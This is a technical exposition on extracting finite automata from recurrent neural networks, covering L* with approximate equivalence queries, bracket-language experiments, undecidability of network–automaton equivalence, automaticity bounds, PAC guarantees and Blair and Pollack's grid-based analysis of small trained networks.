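Running the network on a string answers a membership query directly. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can run the network on every string. Weiss and colleagues answer them approximately by building a second automaton from the network's state vectors and comparing it with the hypothesis.

They divide the space of state vectors into regions, starting with just one. Their program explores the network from its initial vector. In each region, it takes the first vector it found there, feeds the network each possible symbol and records which region the new vector falls in. Meanwhile, it follows the same strings through the hypothesis and looks for two kinds of conflict.

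In the simpler kind, the network and the hypothesis classify the current string differently. The string is then a counterexample.

In the other kind, two strings end in the same region but in different states of the hypothesis. L* always proposes a minimal automaton, so some continuation leads to acceptance from one of these states and rejection from the other. The program appends this continuation to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network and the hypothesis disagree on either extended string, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the network distinguishes the two original strings, so the region is too coarse. Suppose the vectors after "(" and "((" share a region while the hypothesis is the automaton for depth 1. The continuation ")" gives "()" and "(()", and both the network and the hypothesis accept the first and reject the second. A support vector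 machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between two groups of points, then splits the region in two, and the exploration starts again.

If the exploration ends without a conflict, the teacher accepts the hypothesis. The program checks every counterexample on the network, so none is false, and every state of the extracted automaton reflects a distinction the network makes. The program returns the shortest counterexample it has, because long ones often made the automaton much larger without making it generalise better.

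### Eight levels of brackets

Weiss and colleagues used an alphabet of 28 symbols, made up of the two brackets and the letters a to z. The letters may appear anywhere in a string. They trained a GRU and an LSTM, each with two layers of 50 units, on about 44,700 strings. The positive examples had balanced brackets up to depth 11. The negative examples, 43% of the set for the GRU and 36% for the LSTM, were balanced strings with a few small changes. Both networks classified their whole training set correctly. Weiss and colleagues then allowed 400 seconds to extract an automaton from each network.

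The first hypotheses followed the hand trace. The first counterexample was "))", followed by "(())" and then "((()))". Each counterexample after the first raised the depth by one. The letters only added loops to the states. For both networks, L* reached depth 8, and the final automata agreed with the networks on 99.98% of their training strings. Each counterexample took 1 to 14 seconds to find.

For comparison, Weiss and colleagues replaced the exploration with random sampling, testing up to 1,000 strings of each length, shortest first. In the same 400 seconds, this reached depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, with 87.12% and 94.19% agreement. Random sampling is slow here because the alphabet is large. Of the 614,656 strings of length 4, only "(())" exposes the error in the depth-1 hypothesis, so 1,000 random draws have about a 0.16% chance of finding it. Longer strings offer more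 chances because letters can fill the gaps, but one of the sampler's counterexamples for the LSTM, a string of depth 3 padded with letters, still took 231.5 seconds to find. A third method, k-means clustering, fixes the number of regions in advance. With up to 100 regions, it produced at best roughly a depth-3 automaton that also accepted some unbalanced strings.

The regular pattern ended after depth 8, when the GRU's ninth counterexample was a deeply nested, unbalanced string with a v near its centre. The network accepted this string, although it had made no errors on its training set. The next hypothesis resembled a bracket automaton but no longer corresponded to any depth limit. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to peculiarities of its training data.

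The LSTM's counterexamples followed a regular pattern up to depth 9, but the run then timed out while L* was updating its table. For a network that counted correctly over the 28 symbols, the table for depth 8 would have 281 rows, and moving to depth 9 would take about 560 membership queries. The searches for counterexamples had used only 47 of the 400 seconds, so such an update should have finished easily. Weiss and colleagues attribute this time-out, like the others they report, to the network's failure to generalise properly. Brackets are the standard example of L* running forever on a non-regular language. In these two runs, though, the orderly growth that a non-regular language causes lasted for eight levels, and what happened after that depended on the peculiarities of each network.

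### Three causes of endless growth

At least three different situations can make the hypothesis grow for as long as the program runs.

The network's language may be non-regular, as it would be if the network counted brackets perfectly at any depth. In that case, more computing time only produces larger automata.

The language may also be regular but have too many states. For example, a bracket network's counter might work perfectly up to 2,048 and then stop rising, like the 16-bit counter in the previous section. The smallest DFA for this network has 2,050 states, one for each count from 0 to 2,048 and one for failure. With a teacher that returns the shortest counterexamples, L* proposes the same first two thousand hypotheses for this network as for a perfect counter. L* would finish in principle, but it may take far longer than anyone will wait.

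In practice, the limit can be much lower than two thousand states. In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿ. They turned it into a classifier by rejecting strings that contain an improbable symbol, then ran L* on it for 400 seconds. This got as far as n = 20, for which the smallest DFA has 42 states. Each counterexample took less than 5 seconds to find, but the last three completed updates of L*'s table took 46, 54 and 63 seconds. They expect a more efficient version of L* to help, though it would only raise the limit.

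Finally, the network may have learned a simple language badly. Its isolated errors follow no common rule, so L* needs extra states for each one. The clearest case is an LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained to recognise simple email addresses: letters and digits, an @, more letters and digits, and an ending such as ".com", ".net" or ".co." with two more letters. A 13-state DFA can recognise this language. The LSTM classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the extraction found that it accepted "25.net" and "2hs.net", which contain no @. After 178 seconds, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to random. The teacher found a counterexample to it in 4.43 seconds, and the next update of the table did not finish before the time limit. In 400 seconds, random sampling found no errors in the network except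 the one example that the researchers had supplied at the start.

Two other networks show a milder form of the same problem. An LSTM learned strings in which the digits 1 to 5 appear in order, with letters scattered among them. This language needs only seven states, and L* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds. It took another 85 seconds to find that the network also accepted "aca11", which contains no digit above 1. By the end of the 400 seconds, the automaton had 118 states. The automaton for a GRU trained on simple JSON lists, which need only six states, ended with 441. Unlike the email automaton, these two agreed with their networks on all training strings and on at least 99.9% of random ones, so the size of an unfinished automaton does not reliably indicate its quality.

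No finite run can prove which of the three situations applies. The table always contains a finite number of classified strings. Some regular language fits all of them, since a DFA can memorise a finite list, and so does some non-regular language, since longer strings can be classified in any way. The counterexamples can give a hint. If each one adds a pair of brackets to the previous one, the network is probably counting, and if they look like "25.net" and "5x.nem", it is probably making scattered errors. But the GRU's counterexamples followed the first pattern for eight levels before breaking it, and neither pattern shows whether a counter is unlimited or stops at 2,048. Finding that out would require examining the counter itself, for example by checking whether the LSTM's gates are at exactly 1.

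### Stopping too early

An approximate teacher can also make the opposite error and accept a wrong hypothesis. Suppose the vectors after ")" and "((" lie in the same region, and the hypothesis is the bracket automaton for depth 1. This hypothesis leads both strings to the failed state, so the program detects no conflict. It continues only from the vector it found first, the one after ")", and every string that begins with ")" is unbalanced. The program therefore never tests "(())", and the teacher accepts an automaton that wrongly rejects brackets nested two deep.

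Weiss and colleagues take two precautions. They give the teacher one accepted and one rejected string to check against every hypothesis, because the process may otherwise end with a single state. They also make the first split much finer than the later ones, dividing the space along ten dimensions to give up to 1,024 regions. With a limit of 30 seconds, 36 of 54 extractions from networks trained on random regular languages produced exactly the intended automaton. In another, the teacher accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM whose target language needed five states. The automata extracted from that LSTM and two similar ones agreed with their networks only about 93% of the time on average. If the other two matched their networks perfectly, the two-state automaton agreed with its network about 79% of the time.

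In the extended version, Weiss and colleagues also ran the extraction without these precautions, the finer first split and the extra test strings. For ten LSTMs with 500 units per layer, trained on languages with ten states, the average size of the extracted automaton fell from 10.0 states to 1.7, and agreement with the network on random strings fell from 100% to about 55%. In most of these runs, the teacher accepted the first hypothesis.

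Random sampling has the same weakness, which is easier to calculate here. If 1,000 random strings show no disagreement between the network and a given hypothesis, then with 95% confidence the two disagree on less than about 0.3% of strings drawn in the same way. Whether this is enough depends on the length of the strings. For example, an automaton that is correct for depth 1 but rejects any nesting disagrees with a perfect bracket counter over the 28 symbols only on balanced strings with nesting. These make up about 0.02% of the strings of length 10, so 1,000 draws miss the error about four times in five. At length 30 the share is about 0.7%, and 1,000 draws almost certainly find the error. But even at length 30, an automaton that fails only from depth 3 on disagrees with the counter on just 0.02% or so of strings.

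A growing automaton is therefore better evidence than one that has stopped growing. Each counterexample proves that the last hypothesis was wrong, but the teacher accepts a hypothesis when its search finds no counterexample, which doesn't prove that none exists. Weiss and colleagues say that their procedure can finish without guaranteeing that the automaton is equivalent to the network.

### Comparing a network with an automaton

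In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) give the main results on whether a better algorithm could answer equivalence queries exactly. They study language models rather than classifiers. Their networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units and rational weights, compute with unlimited precision, and give a probability for each next symbol and for the end of the string. The weight of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive symbols and of its end. They compare such a network with a probabilistic automaton, which has finitely many states and a fixed table of probabilities for each state.

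They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such network and every deterministic probabilistic automaton, whether the two give the same weight to every string. The proof uses Siegelmann and Sontag's construction to build a network that simulates any given Turing machine on any given input. The initial state vector stores the input, and one unit stays at 0 until the machine halts. The alphabet contains only the symbol a, and the network runs another step for each a it reads. While the halting unit is at 0, another a and the end of the string both have probability 1/2, so the string aⁿ has weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. If the machine halts, the probability of another a rises to 2/3. An automaton with a single state can give every aⁿ the weight 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The network and this automaton therefore agree on all strings exactly when the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a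 Turing machine halts.

No algorithm can therefore compute a distance between such a network and an automaton, since the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent. An algorithm also cannot decide whether the network gives any string in a given regular language a weight above a given threshold. Someone verifying the network would want to answer a similar question, whether it ever assigns a high probability to a forbidden string. Comparing the network and the automaton only on strings up to a length m is decidable, but it is EXP-hard, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

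Their construction also works for accept-or-reject networks, which their theorem does not mention. A network that accepts aⁿ if and only if the halting unit has reached 1 rejects every string exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can therefore decide whether such a network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything, so an exact teacher for L* is impossible for recurrent networks with unlimited precision.

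The results are more favourable for *consistent* language models, whose weights over all strings add up to 1. For these networks, with any computable activation function, Marzouk and de la Higuera show that it is decidable whether the network's and automaton's weights differ by more than a given c on at least one string. The algorithm compares the weights one string at a time until the strings covered have a total weight of at least 1 − c in both models. Every remaining string then has a weight of at most c in each model, so the two weights cannot differ by more than c.

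They prove that the comparison is NP-hard when it covers only strings up to a given length, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. They easily extend this result to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with finite precision, because the network in the proof does not use its memory and needs only two bits per number. The hardness comes entirely from the automaton, which encodes a logical formula and can have several transitions for the same symbol. We can therefore conclude little from the proof about the deterministic automata that L* constructs.

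The undecidability results do not apply to real networks, whose fixed precision makes them equivalent to very large DFAs. In principle, one could compare a network with a hypothesis exactly by following every reachable state vector. The GRU in the bracket experiment has up to 2³²⁰⁰ state vectors at 32 bits per number, so this is infeasible unless only a tiny fraction of them can occur.

### Extraction without equivalence queries

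Some methods avoid the problem by learning from a fixed sample. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) observes that active methods, which query the network during learning, are still mainly extensions of L*. It proposes a passive method that needs only a set of recorded runs and also works when the inputs are real-valued vectors instead of symbols from a finite alphabet. It compares this method with earlier extraction methods on networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven regular languages over two symbols. Each of these languages has an exact automaton with at most five states, so the comparison does not test what happens when no exact automaton exists.

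The method in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) first builds a tree with one state for every prefix in the sample. It then merges two states if the network classifies both prefixes alike and the corresponding state vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 1 − κ for a small κ that the user chooses. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton classify strings outside the sample. With simple recurrent networks, the method recovered all seven Tomita languages. It worked better if training continued after the network reached perfect accuracy, because the extra training made the state vectors cluster more tightly.

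This procedure always ends, because the tree is finite and each merge removes a state, so it gives no warning if the network counts. Merrill and Tsilivis note that an automaton extracted from an LSTM may be only a finite-state approximation of more complex behaviour, and suggest a counter automaton as a better target. Suppose a network stores the number d of open brackets in the vector (1, d). With κ = 0.01, the method keeps depths 2 and 3 apart, because the cosine between their vectors is 0.98995, but it can merge depths 3 and 4, whose cosine is 0.997. A smaller κ would move this boundary to a greater depth, so the depth at which the automaton loses count depends on the user's choice of κ, even if the network never loses count.

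## What the unfinished automaton approximates

When an extraction runs out of time, Weiss and colleagues return the last automaton L* proposed. They report that these unfinished automata still generalise well to their networks. If the network counts brackets, no finite automaton can match it on strings of every length, so "generalise well" must mean something weaker than equality. It could mean that the automaton and the network agree on every string up to some length, or that they rarely disagree on random strings.

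A small example shows how these meanings differ. The fourth hypothesis in the previous section's bracket trace is an automaton that accepts exactly the balanced strings of depth 3 or less. It has five states, one for each number of open brackets from 0 to 3 and one for failure. The shortest string it gets wrong is "(((())))".

### Agreement up to a length

The depth-3 automaton correctly classifies every string of up to 7 symbols, because a balanced string of depth 4 has at least 8. *Automaticity* (Shallit and Breitbart, 1994) studies how many states such agreement requires. The *automaticity* of a language L is a function A(n), the number of states in the smallest DFA that agrees with L on all strings of length n or less. The DFA may do anything on longer strings, which reduces the number of states it needs. A DFA that accepted the balanced strings of up to 7 symbols and rejected everything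 longer would need 11 states instead of 5, because it would have to track length as well as depth.

For balanced brackets of one type, A(n) = ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 for every n ≥ 1, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. This many states are enough because a balanced string of length at most n has depth at most ⌊n/2⌋, and the automaton for that depth has ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 states.

Glaister and Shallit's *Automaticity III* uses a length-limited version of the Nerode argument to show that fewer states are not enough. Two prefixes x and y are *n-dissimilar* if there is a continuation w such that xw and yw both have length at most n and exactly one of them is in the language. A DFA that is correct up to length n must send such prefixes to different states. The prefixes consisting of 0, 1, 2, ..., ⌊n/2⌋ opening brackets are pairwise n-dissimilar. For any two of them, with i and j brackets and i < j, adding i closing brackets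 completes the first but not the second, and the longer result has i + j < n symbols. The prefix ")" is n-dissimilar to all of them because nothing can complete it. These ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 prefixes therefore each need their own state.

Agreement up to 20 symbols therefore requires 12 states, and agreement up to 1,000 symbols requires 502. Every two extra symbols require one more state. With two types of bracket, each of the 2ⁱ strings of i opening brackets needs a separate state, so by the same argument A(n) = 2^(⌊n/2⌋+1). Agreement then requires 2,048 states for 20 symbols and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for 100.

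In *Some Bounds on the Storage Requirements of Sequential Machines and Turing Machines* (1967), Richard Karp proved that for every non-regular language, there are infinitely many n for which any DFA that agrees with the language on strings up to length n has more than n/2 + 1 states. Shallit's *Automaticity and Rationality* (2000) states the bound as at least (n + 3)/2, which is equivalent because the number of states is an integer.

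The proof uses Edward Moore's result that two DFAs with p and q states agree on all strings if they agree on all strings up to length p + q − 2. Suppose the automaticity rises between r and r + 1. Then a smallest DFA for length r must make an error at length r + 1, whereas a smallest DFA for length r + 1 does not. The two agree up to length r but not up to r + 1, so by Moore's result A(r) + A(r + 1) − 2 is at least r + 1. Therefore either A(r) is at least (r + 3)/2 or A(r + 1) is at least (r + 4)/2, so Karp's bound holds at length r or r + 1. The automaticity of a non-regular language rises infinitely often, because a language is regular exactly when A(n) stays below some fixed number.

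The theorem guarantees its bound only for infinitely many n because the automaticity of some languages falls below it at other lengths. Balanced brackets meet the bound exactly at every length, since they need ⌊n/2⌋ + 2 states, the smallest whole number that is at least (n + 3)/2. By this measure they are about as easy to approximate as a non-regular language can be. The language of strings with equally many 0's and 1's needs n + 1 states, because the count can go below zero as well as above it. In *Automaticity II*, Pomerance, Robson and Shallit (1995) show that almost every language over a one-letter alphabet needs more than n − 2 log₂ n − 2 log₂ log₂ n states for large n. For the prime numbers in binary, read from the last digit to the first, Shallit cites a lower bound that grows exponentially, like 2^(n/43).

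No fixed automaton is therefore enough for a non-regular language. Karp's theorem also rules out a sequence of automata whose size grows too slowly. Glaister and Shallit note that if A(n) grows no faster than a power of log n, it is bounded, and the language is regular.

### Small error on random strings

There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets. Of these, 16,796 are balanced, and 4,181 of the balanced ones stay within depth 3. The depth-3 automaton is wrong only about the other 12,615 balanced strings, so it classifies 98.8% of all strings correctly but rejects 75% of the balanced ones.

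The score is high because balanced strings are rare. A one-state DFA that rejects everything scores 98.4%. At length 40, the depth-3 automaton's score rises to 99.4%, although it rejects 99% of the balanced strings. The proportion of length-n strings that are balanced shrinks roughly like 1/n^(3/2), so the error of every depth-limited automaton tends to zero, as does the error of the automaton that rejects everything.

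Suppose instead that a random source generates balanced strings with the grammar from the first section, replacing each S with (S)S with probability p and with nothing otherwise. The depth-3 automaton accepts 99.2% of these strings if p is 1/4 and 80% if p is 1/2. Across all the distributions so far, the proportion of balanced strings that the same automaton misses ranges from 0.8% to 99%.

For any language, any fixed distribution over strings and any ε above zero, some DFA approximates the language with error below ε. A finite set of strings carries more than 1 − ε of the probability, and a DFA can be built to accept exactly those that belong to the language. This holds even for languages that no computer program can decide. Low error under a distribution is therefore no evidence that a network's language is close to regular in structure.

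Work on regular approximation gets stronger conclusions by approximating a language L from both sides. In *Asymptotic Approximation by Regular Languages*, Sin'ya (2020) looks for regular languages K and M, with K contained in L and L contained in M. The size of the gap is the *density* of the strings in M but not in K, which is the long-run average, over lengths, of the proportion of strings of each length that are in the gap. L is *REG-measurable* if K and M can be chosen to make this density arbitrarily small.

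Balanced brackets have this property, but no single pair of regular languages reduces the gap to zero. Any string of brackets can be made part of a balanced one by adding enough opening brackets before it and closing brackets after it. Sin'ya uses his earlier theorem that a regular language has positive density if every string occurs inside some string in the language. So every regular language that contains all balanced strings also contains a positive fraction of all strings.

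The fraction can be small, however. A cyclic counter with k states adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one, modulo k, and accepts if it ends at 0. It accepts every balanced string, but for odd k it accepts only about 1/k of all long strings, which goes to zero as k grows. The empty language is sufficient for the approximation from inside. The depth-3 automaton also approximates the language from inside, but its density is zero too, so by Sin'ya's measure it is no better than the empty language.

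Not every simple language can be approximated this way. Sin'ya uses a theorem of Eisman and Ravikumar to contrast brackets with the *majority language*, the strings with more a's than b's, which a machine can recognise with a single count that goes above or below zero. Any regular language that contains the majority language contains almost all strings, and any regular language inside it contains almost none. About half of all strings are in the majority language, but regular approximations from inside and outside give no information about its size.

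The cyclic counter with k = 5 has as many states as the depth-3 automaton, so comparing the two at length 20 is fair. The last column below gives the score on a test with half its strings drawn at random from the balanced strings and half from the unbalanced ones, much like the mix researchers usually train a classifier on.

| Automaton | States | Correct on all strings of length 20 | Balanced strings accepted | Correct on the half-and-half test |
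|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 1 | 98.4% | 0% | 50% |
| Depth 3 | 5 | 98.8% | 24.9% | 62.4% |
| Cyclic counter, k = 5 | 5 | 81.0% | 100% | 90.4% |

The depth-3 automaton is better on uniformly random strings, but the cyclic counter is much better on the mixed test. The cyclic counter is worse when measured by agreement on all strings up to a given length, because it wrongly accepts the two-symbol string ")(".

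### What a probably-approximately-correct guarantee promises

A teacher that answers equivalence queries by sampling can offer a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. This means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of the sample, the accepted hypothesis and the network disagree with probability at most ε on a new string drawn from the same distribution as the sample.

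If a hypothesis has an error above ε, the probability that m independent random strings all fail to reveal it is below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). To bring this down to δ, the teacher needs m = ln(1/δ)/ε strings. For ε = 2% and δ = 5%, that is 150 strings. L* sends many hypotheses, and each test is another chance of a wrong acceptance, so the teacher has to divide δ among the tests. It can allow δ/2 for the first test, δ/4 for the second and so on. The first test then needs about 185 strings, and each later test needs about 35 more than the one before it.

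Suppose the network is a perfect bracket counter and the teacher draws uniformly from the strings of length 20. The depth-3 automaton has an error of 1.2% and the automaton that rejects everything has an error of 1.6%, so both satisfy the guarantee for ε = 2%. A sample of 150 strings would show no disagreement between the network and the depth-3 automaton about 16% of the time, and L* would then stop.

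L* can therefore terminate with a PAC teacher even though the target is not regular. The depth at which it stops depends on ε, the distribution and which strings happen to be sampled, and does not indicate the depth at which the network stops counting. The PAC guarantee is informative about balanced strings only if they are common in the distribution, including deeply nested ones.

### Smallest for its table

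L* builds an automaton that fits the replies in its observation table, and does not optimize for a good approximation in either sense. No two access strings have the same row, so no DFA that fits the table can have fewer states than the hypothesis. But a different DFA of the same size may stay correct on longer strings.

The bracket trace contains a case of this. After the first counterexample, the columns are the empty string ε and ")". The prefixes ")" and "((" both have the entries 0 and 0, which match no existing access string. In the trace, the algorithm made ")" the new access string, which gave the depth-1 automaton, but it could equally have chosen "((". A closing bracket after "((" would then lead to the state for one open bracket, because "(()" needs one more closing bracket. Since ")" would share the state of "((", a second ")" would also take the automaton to the state for one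 open bracket, and a third would take it to the accepting state.

This hypothesis has three states and fits every entry in its table. It correctly accepts "(())", which the depth-1 automaton rejects. But it also accepts ")))", an error at length 3, while the depth-1 automaton makes no errors below length 4. Both automata have three states and come from the same counterexample, and they differ only because of an arbitrary choice between two rows.

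With the choices made in the trace and a teacher that always returns a shortest counterexample, each hypothesis from depth 1 on is as small as any DFA that agrees with the brackets up to the same length. This holds for the example, but L* does not in general favor automata that are right about short strings. Its table contains no probabilities, so a single counterexample adds a state even if the string would almost never occur in use, as happened with the isolated errors of the email network in the previous section.

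### What a proof about the automaton says about the network

Every string that the depth-3 automaton accepts, of any length, is balanced. This is because the number of each state other than the failure state equals the number of open brackets, and a string that at any point has closed more brackets than it has opened ends in the failure state. Whether the network from which L* extracted the automaton also accepts only balanced strings depends on how the two are related.

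The automaton rejects every unbalanced string, so the network must also reject every unbalanced string on which the two are known to agree. One way to establish agreement is to run both on every string up to some length. With two symbols, there are 2,097,151 strings of up to 20 symbols, few enough to check. With the 28 symbols of the bracket experiment, there are already about 14 billion strings of up to 7 symbols. A network that counts first disagrees with the depth-3 automaton at length 8, so the proof would cover only strings of up to 7 symbols even if longer ones could be checked.

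A network can disagree with the automaton without violating the property. For example, a perfect counter accepts "(((())))", which is balanced, but the automaton rejects it. However, nobody can tell from the automaton alone whether a disagreement is harmless. The depth-8 automaton that Weiss and colleagues extracted from their GRU accepted only balanced strings, but the GRU accepted an unbalanced string, which became the next counterexample.

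Statistical agreement supports a weaker claim about the network. Suppose a network and the depth-3 automaton agree on 1,000 random strings of length 20. With 95% confidence, they disagree on less than about 0.3% of all strings of that length. The automaton accepts only balanced strings, so the network accepts an unbalanced string on less than about 0.3% of random inputs. But the automaton itself accepts only 0.4% of them. A network could accept the same 4,181 strings and some 3,100 unbalanced ones and still be within the limit, and more than two fifths of the strings it accepted would be unbalanced. The limit applies only to random strings, so it gives no guarantee if an attacker chooses the inputs.

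If an automaton accepts everything that the network accepts, any property that holds for every string the automaton accepts also holds for every string the network accepts, at all lengths. For a perfect bracket counter, the cyclic counters meet this condition, but the depth-3 automaton does not. From the cyclic counter with k = 5, we can conclude only that the numbers of opening and closing brackets in an accepted string differ by a multiple of 5. A larger k gives a stronger conclusion, but no finite k is enough to show that every accepted string is balanced. To conclude that the network accepts every balanced string of depth 3 or less, we need an automaton whose accepted strings are all accepted by the network, and the depth-3 automaton meets that condition.

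In both cases, someone has to prove the inclusion for the network itself. The halting-problem construction of Marzouk and de la Higuera rules out a general algorithm for this when precision is unlimited.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) starts from the property instead. A user writes the property as a regular expression or a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and compiles it into a DFA. The paper defines when a network is ε-approximately correct with respect to that DFA, where ε is an error parameter. No DFA can express "every accepted string is balanced", so the user would have to check regular properties that follow from it, such as that no accepted string begins with a closing bracket.

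Violations found in the extracted automaton are easier to carry over to the network than proofs about the automaton. If the extraction turns up an unbalanced string that the network accepts, running the network once on that string confirms the fault, even if the automaton is a poor approximation.

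## Small networks trained on regular languages that learned non-regular ones

A network trained on a regular language may have no exact finite automaton, just like a network that learns aⁿbⁿ or balanced brackets perfectly. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) trained seven very small recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars, whose smallest DFAs have two to five states. All seven learned their training strings, but three apparently never matched any finite automaton.

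### Seventeen numbers and about twenty strings

Each network has two state units, so its state vector is a point in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Each input symbol, 0 or 1, has its own map, w₀ or w₁, which moves the point by taking weighted sums of the two coordinates, adding constants and applying tanh. After the last symbol, the network accepts if the point lies on one side of a straight line and rejects if on the other. Training adjusts 17 numbers: six for each map, three for the line and two for the starting point.

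Blair and Pollack used the training strings from Tomita's 1982 study without the empty string, which left 15 to 24 strings per language. For the language whose strings repeat "10", the network saw five strings to accept and ten to reject. Infinitely many languages fit such a short list, and most of them are not regular. Blair and Pollack therefore treat regularity as a property of the trained network rather than its training data.

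### Splitting regions by where they lead

To find a network's automaton, Blair and Pollack consider only the points the network can reach from its starting point. They first divide these into accepting and rejecting points, using the network's own line. They then repeatedly split each region according to where its points go next. The *pre-image* of a region U under w₀ is the set of reachable points that w₀ moves into U. In each round, two points stay together only if they lie in the same pre-images of the current regions under both maps. After i rounds, two points share a region exactly when every continuation of up to i symbols leads to the same outcome from both. L* refines its states similarly, but it uses only the network's answers.

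Each round also gives an automaton with one state per region. It has an edge labelled 0 from U to V if w₀ moves at least one point of U into V. Edges labelled 1 follow the same rule. If a region's points go to different regions on the same symbol, its state has several edges with that label, and the automaton is *nondeterministic*.

Once every state has a single edge for each symbol, the automaton is a DFA that accepts exactly the strings the network accepts. It starts in the region that contains the network's starting point. Whenever a symbol moves the network's point into a region V, the automaton's only edge for that symbol leads to V, so it moves there too. At the end of the string, the automaton is therefore in the region that contains the network's point, and that region is either entirely accepting or entirely rejecting. No further splits occur, because all points in a region now go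 to the same region on each symbol.

A deterministic result thus proves that the network's language is regular, so if the language is not regular, the splitting never stops. Conversely, if the language is regular and has N Nerode classes, there can never be more than N regions, so the splitting must stop.

For example, the intended language of network 4 is the set of strings without three 0's in a row. The line first separates rejecting points from accepting ones. The next round separates out the accepting points from which one more 0 leads to rejection. A further round separates the points from which two 0's lead to rejection from those that need three. The four resulting regions correspond to strings that already contain three 0's in a row and to accepted strings that end in two, one or no 0's. The resulting automaton is deterministic.

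Even an unfinished automaton can support proofs about the network. Every route the network takes through the regions is also a route through the nondeterministic automaton, so if none of the automaton's routes for a string ends in an accepting state, the network rejects that string. The automaton therefore accepts everything the network accepts, as the previous section required for carrying over a proof. For network 2, trained on repetitions of 10, the early automata indicate that it rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110 and accepts 10, 1010, 101010 and so on. Its only mistakes on non-empty strings must therefore be accepting extra strings, all ending in 0.

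### Comparing two grids

Nobody can compute these regions exactly for a trained network, so Blair and Pollack laid a grid over the square and rounded each move to the nearest grid point. On a finite grid, the splitting always ends, even if the network's language is not regular. They therefore ran the splitting on grids of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points and compared the largest automata. The size should settle as the resolution increases if the language is regular, and grow rapidly if it is not.

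The table gives these sizes for each network when it had learned its training strings, along with the later outcome. An epoch is one pass through the training strings.

| Network | Intended language | Smallest DFA | 200 × 200 | 500 × 500 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only 1's | 2 | 2 | 2 | regular |
| 2 | 10 repeated | 3 | 341 | 881 | still non-regular after 10,000 epochs |
| 3 | no odd run of 0's after an odd run of 1's | 5 | 272 | 808 | still non-regular after 10,000 epochs |
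| 4 | no three 0's in a row | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | regular by epoch 400, 4 states |
| 5 | even numbers of 0's and of 1's | 4 | 21 | 7 | regular |
| 6 | numbers of 0's and 1's differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | regular by epoch 600, 3 states |
| 7 | 0's, then 1's, then 0's, then 1's, where any block may be empty | 5 | 264 | 806 | still non-regular after 10,000 epochs |

On the finer grid, which has 6.25 times as many points, the automata for networks 2, 3 and 7 were 2.6 to 3.1 times as large, and the one for network 6 was 5.5 times as large, so none of the four appears to be approaching a fixed size.

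Network 5's DFA shrank instead, from 21 states to 7, because the coarse grid had created distinctions that disappeared at higher resolution. The network's reachable points are scattered over the square without obvious clusters, so clustering methods would have had trouble with it. If the seven-state result is right, this network also learned a different language from the intended one, which needs only four states. No DFA with fewer than seven states would accept the network's language, because the procedure separates two points only if some continuation distinguishes them.

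Blair and Pollack call the comparison strong empirical evidence rather than a formal proof. A regular network with, say, 5,000 states could also produce 341 states on one grid and 881 on the other. Blair and Pollack do not claim the method is efficient in higher dimensions. With the same 500 steps per coordinate, a network with ten state values would require about 10²⁷ grid points.

### A change of 0.004

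Network 4 had learned its training strings by epoch 200 but was still non-regular at epoch 371, when the finer grid gave automata of up to 2,564 states. In the next epoch the weights moved a total distance of only 0.004, and the splitting then ended after three steps with the four-state DFA that Tomita had found by exhaustive search.

A possible explanation is that, to implement the four-state DFA, the network needs a rejecting region that no symbol leads out of. If a small part of this region maps back into the accepting region, some strings containing 000 can be accepted again, and longer continuations can create many more distinctions. A tiny change in the weights could prevent this. Neither perfect training accuracy nor closeness to the weights of a regular network shows that a network is regular.

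Blair and Pollack conclude that the languages that are simple for these networks differ from those that are simple in automata theory. With so little data, a non-regular language was easier for most of the networks to fit than the small regular one. Blair and Pollack suggest that more comprehensive training sets might prevent this.

### State vectors that drift apart

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that extracting automata from recurrent networks can give illusory results. Extraction methods usually merge state vectors that are close together, but vectors that are close now can lead to different outputs later.

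Kolen's example network has three state units and outputs A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from a thousand vectors inside a ball of radius 0.01. At step 7, they first lay on both sides of the output boundary. By step 17 they were spreading along a sheet, and by step 50 they covered the whole region that the network's state occupies in the long run. The greatest distance between them grew exponentially until it reached the size of that region, which is *sensitivity to initial conditions*, one of the three properties that define chaos.

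A single number x between 0 and 1 can show the same behaviour. Suppose each step doubles x and keeps only the fractional part, and the output is A if x is below 1/2 and B otherwise. Kolen uses this map too, with a different output rule. If we divide the interval into 1,024 equal regions, each step stretches every region across two regions. The extracted automaton therefore has two possible next states from every state, although the system is deterministic. The same happens with a million regions. Kolen adds that it is probably intractable to tell a nondeterministic machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

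However, sensitivity does not prove that the network's language is non-regular. The map is equally sensitive whether x starts at 1/3 or at an irrational number. If x starts at exactly 1/3, it alternates between 1/3 and 2/3, and a two-state automaton reproduces the outputs. From an irrational number, the outputs never become periodic, so no finite automaton can reproduce them. Kolen's argument therefore counts against methods that merge neighbouring vectors, while Blair and Pollack's procedure uses only reachable points and would immediately find the two states from 1/3.

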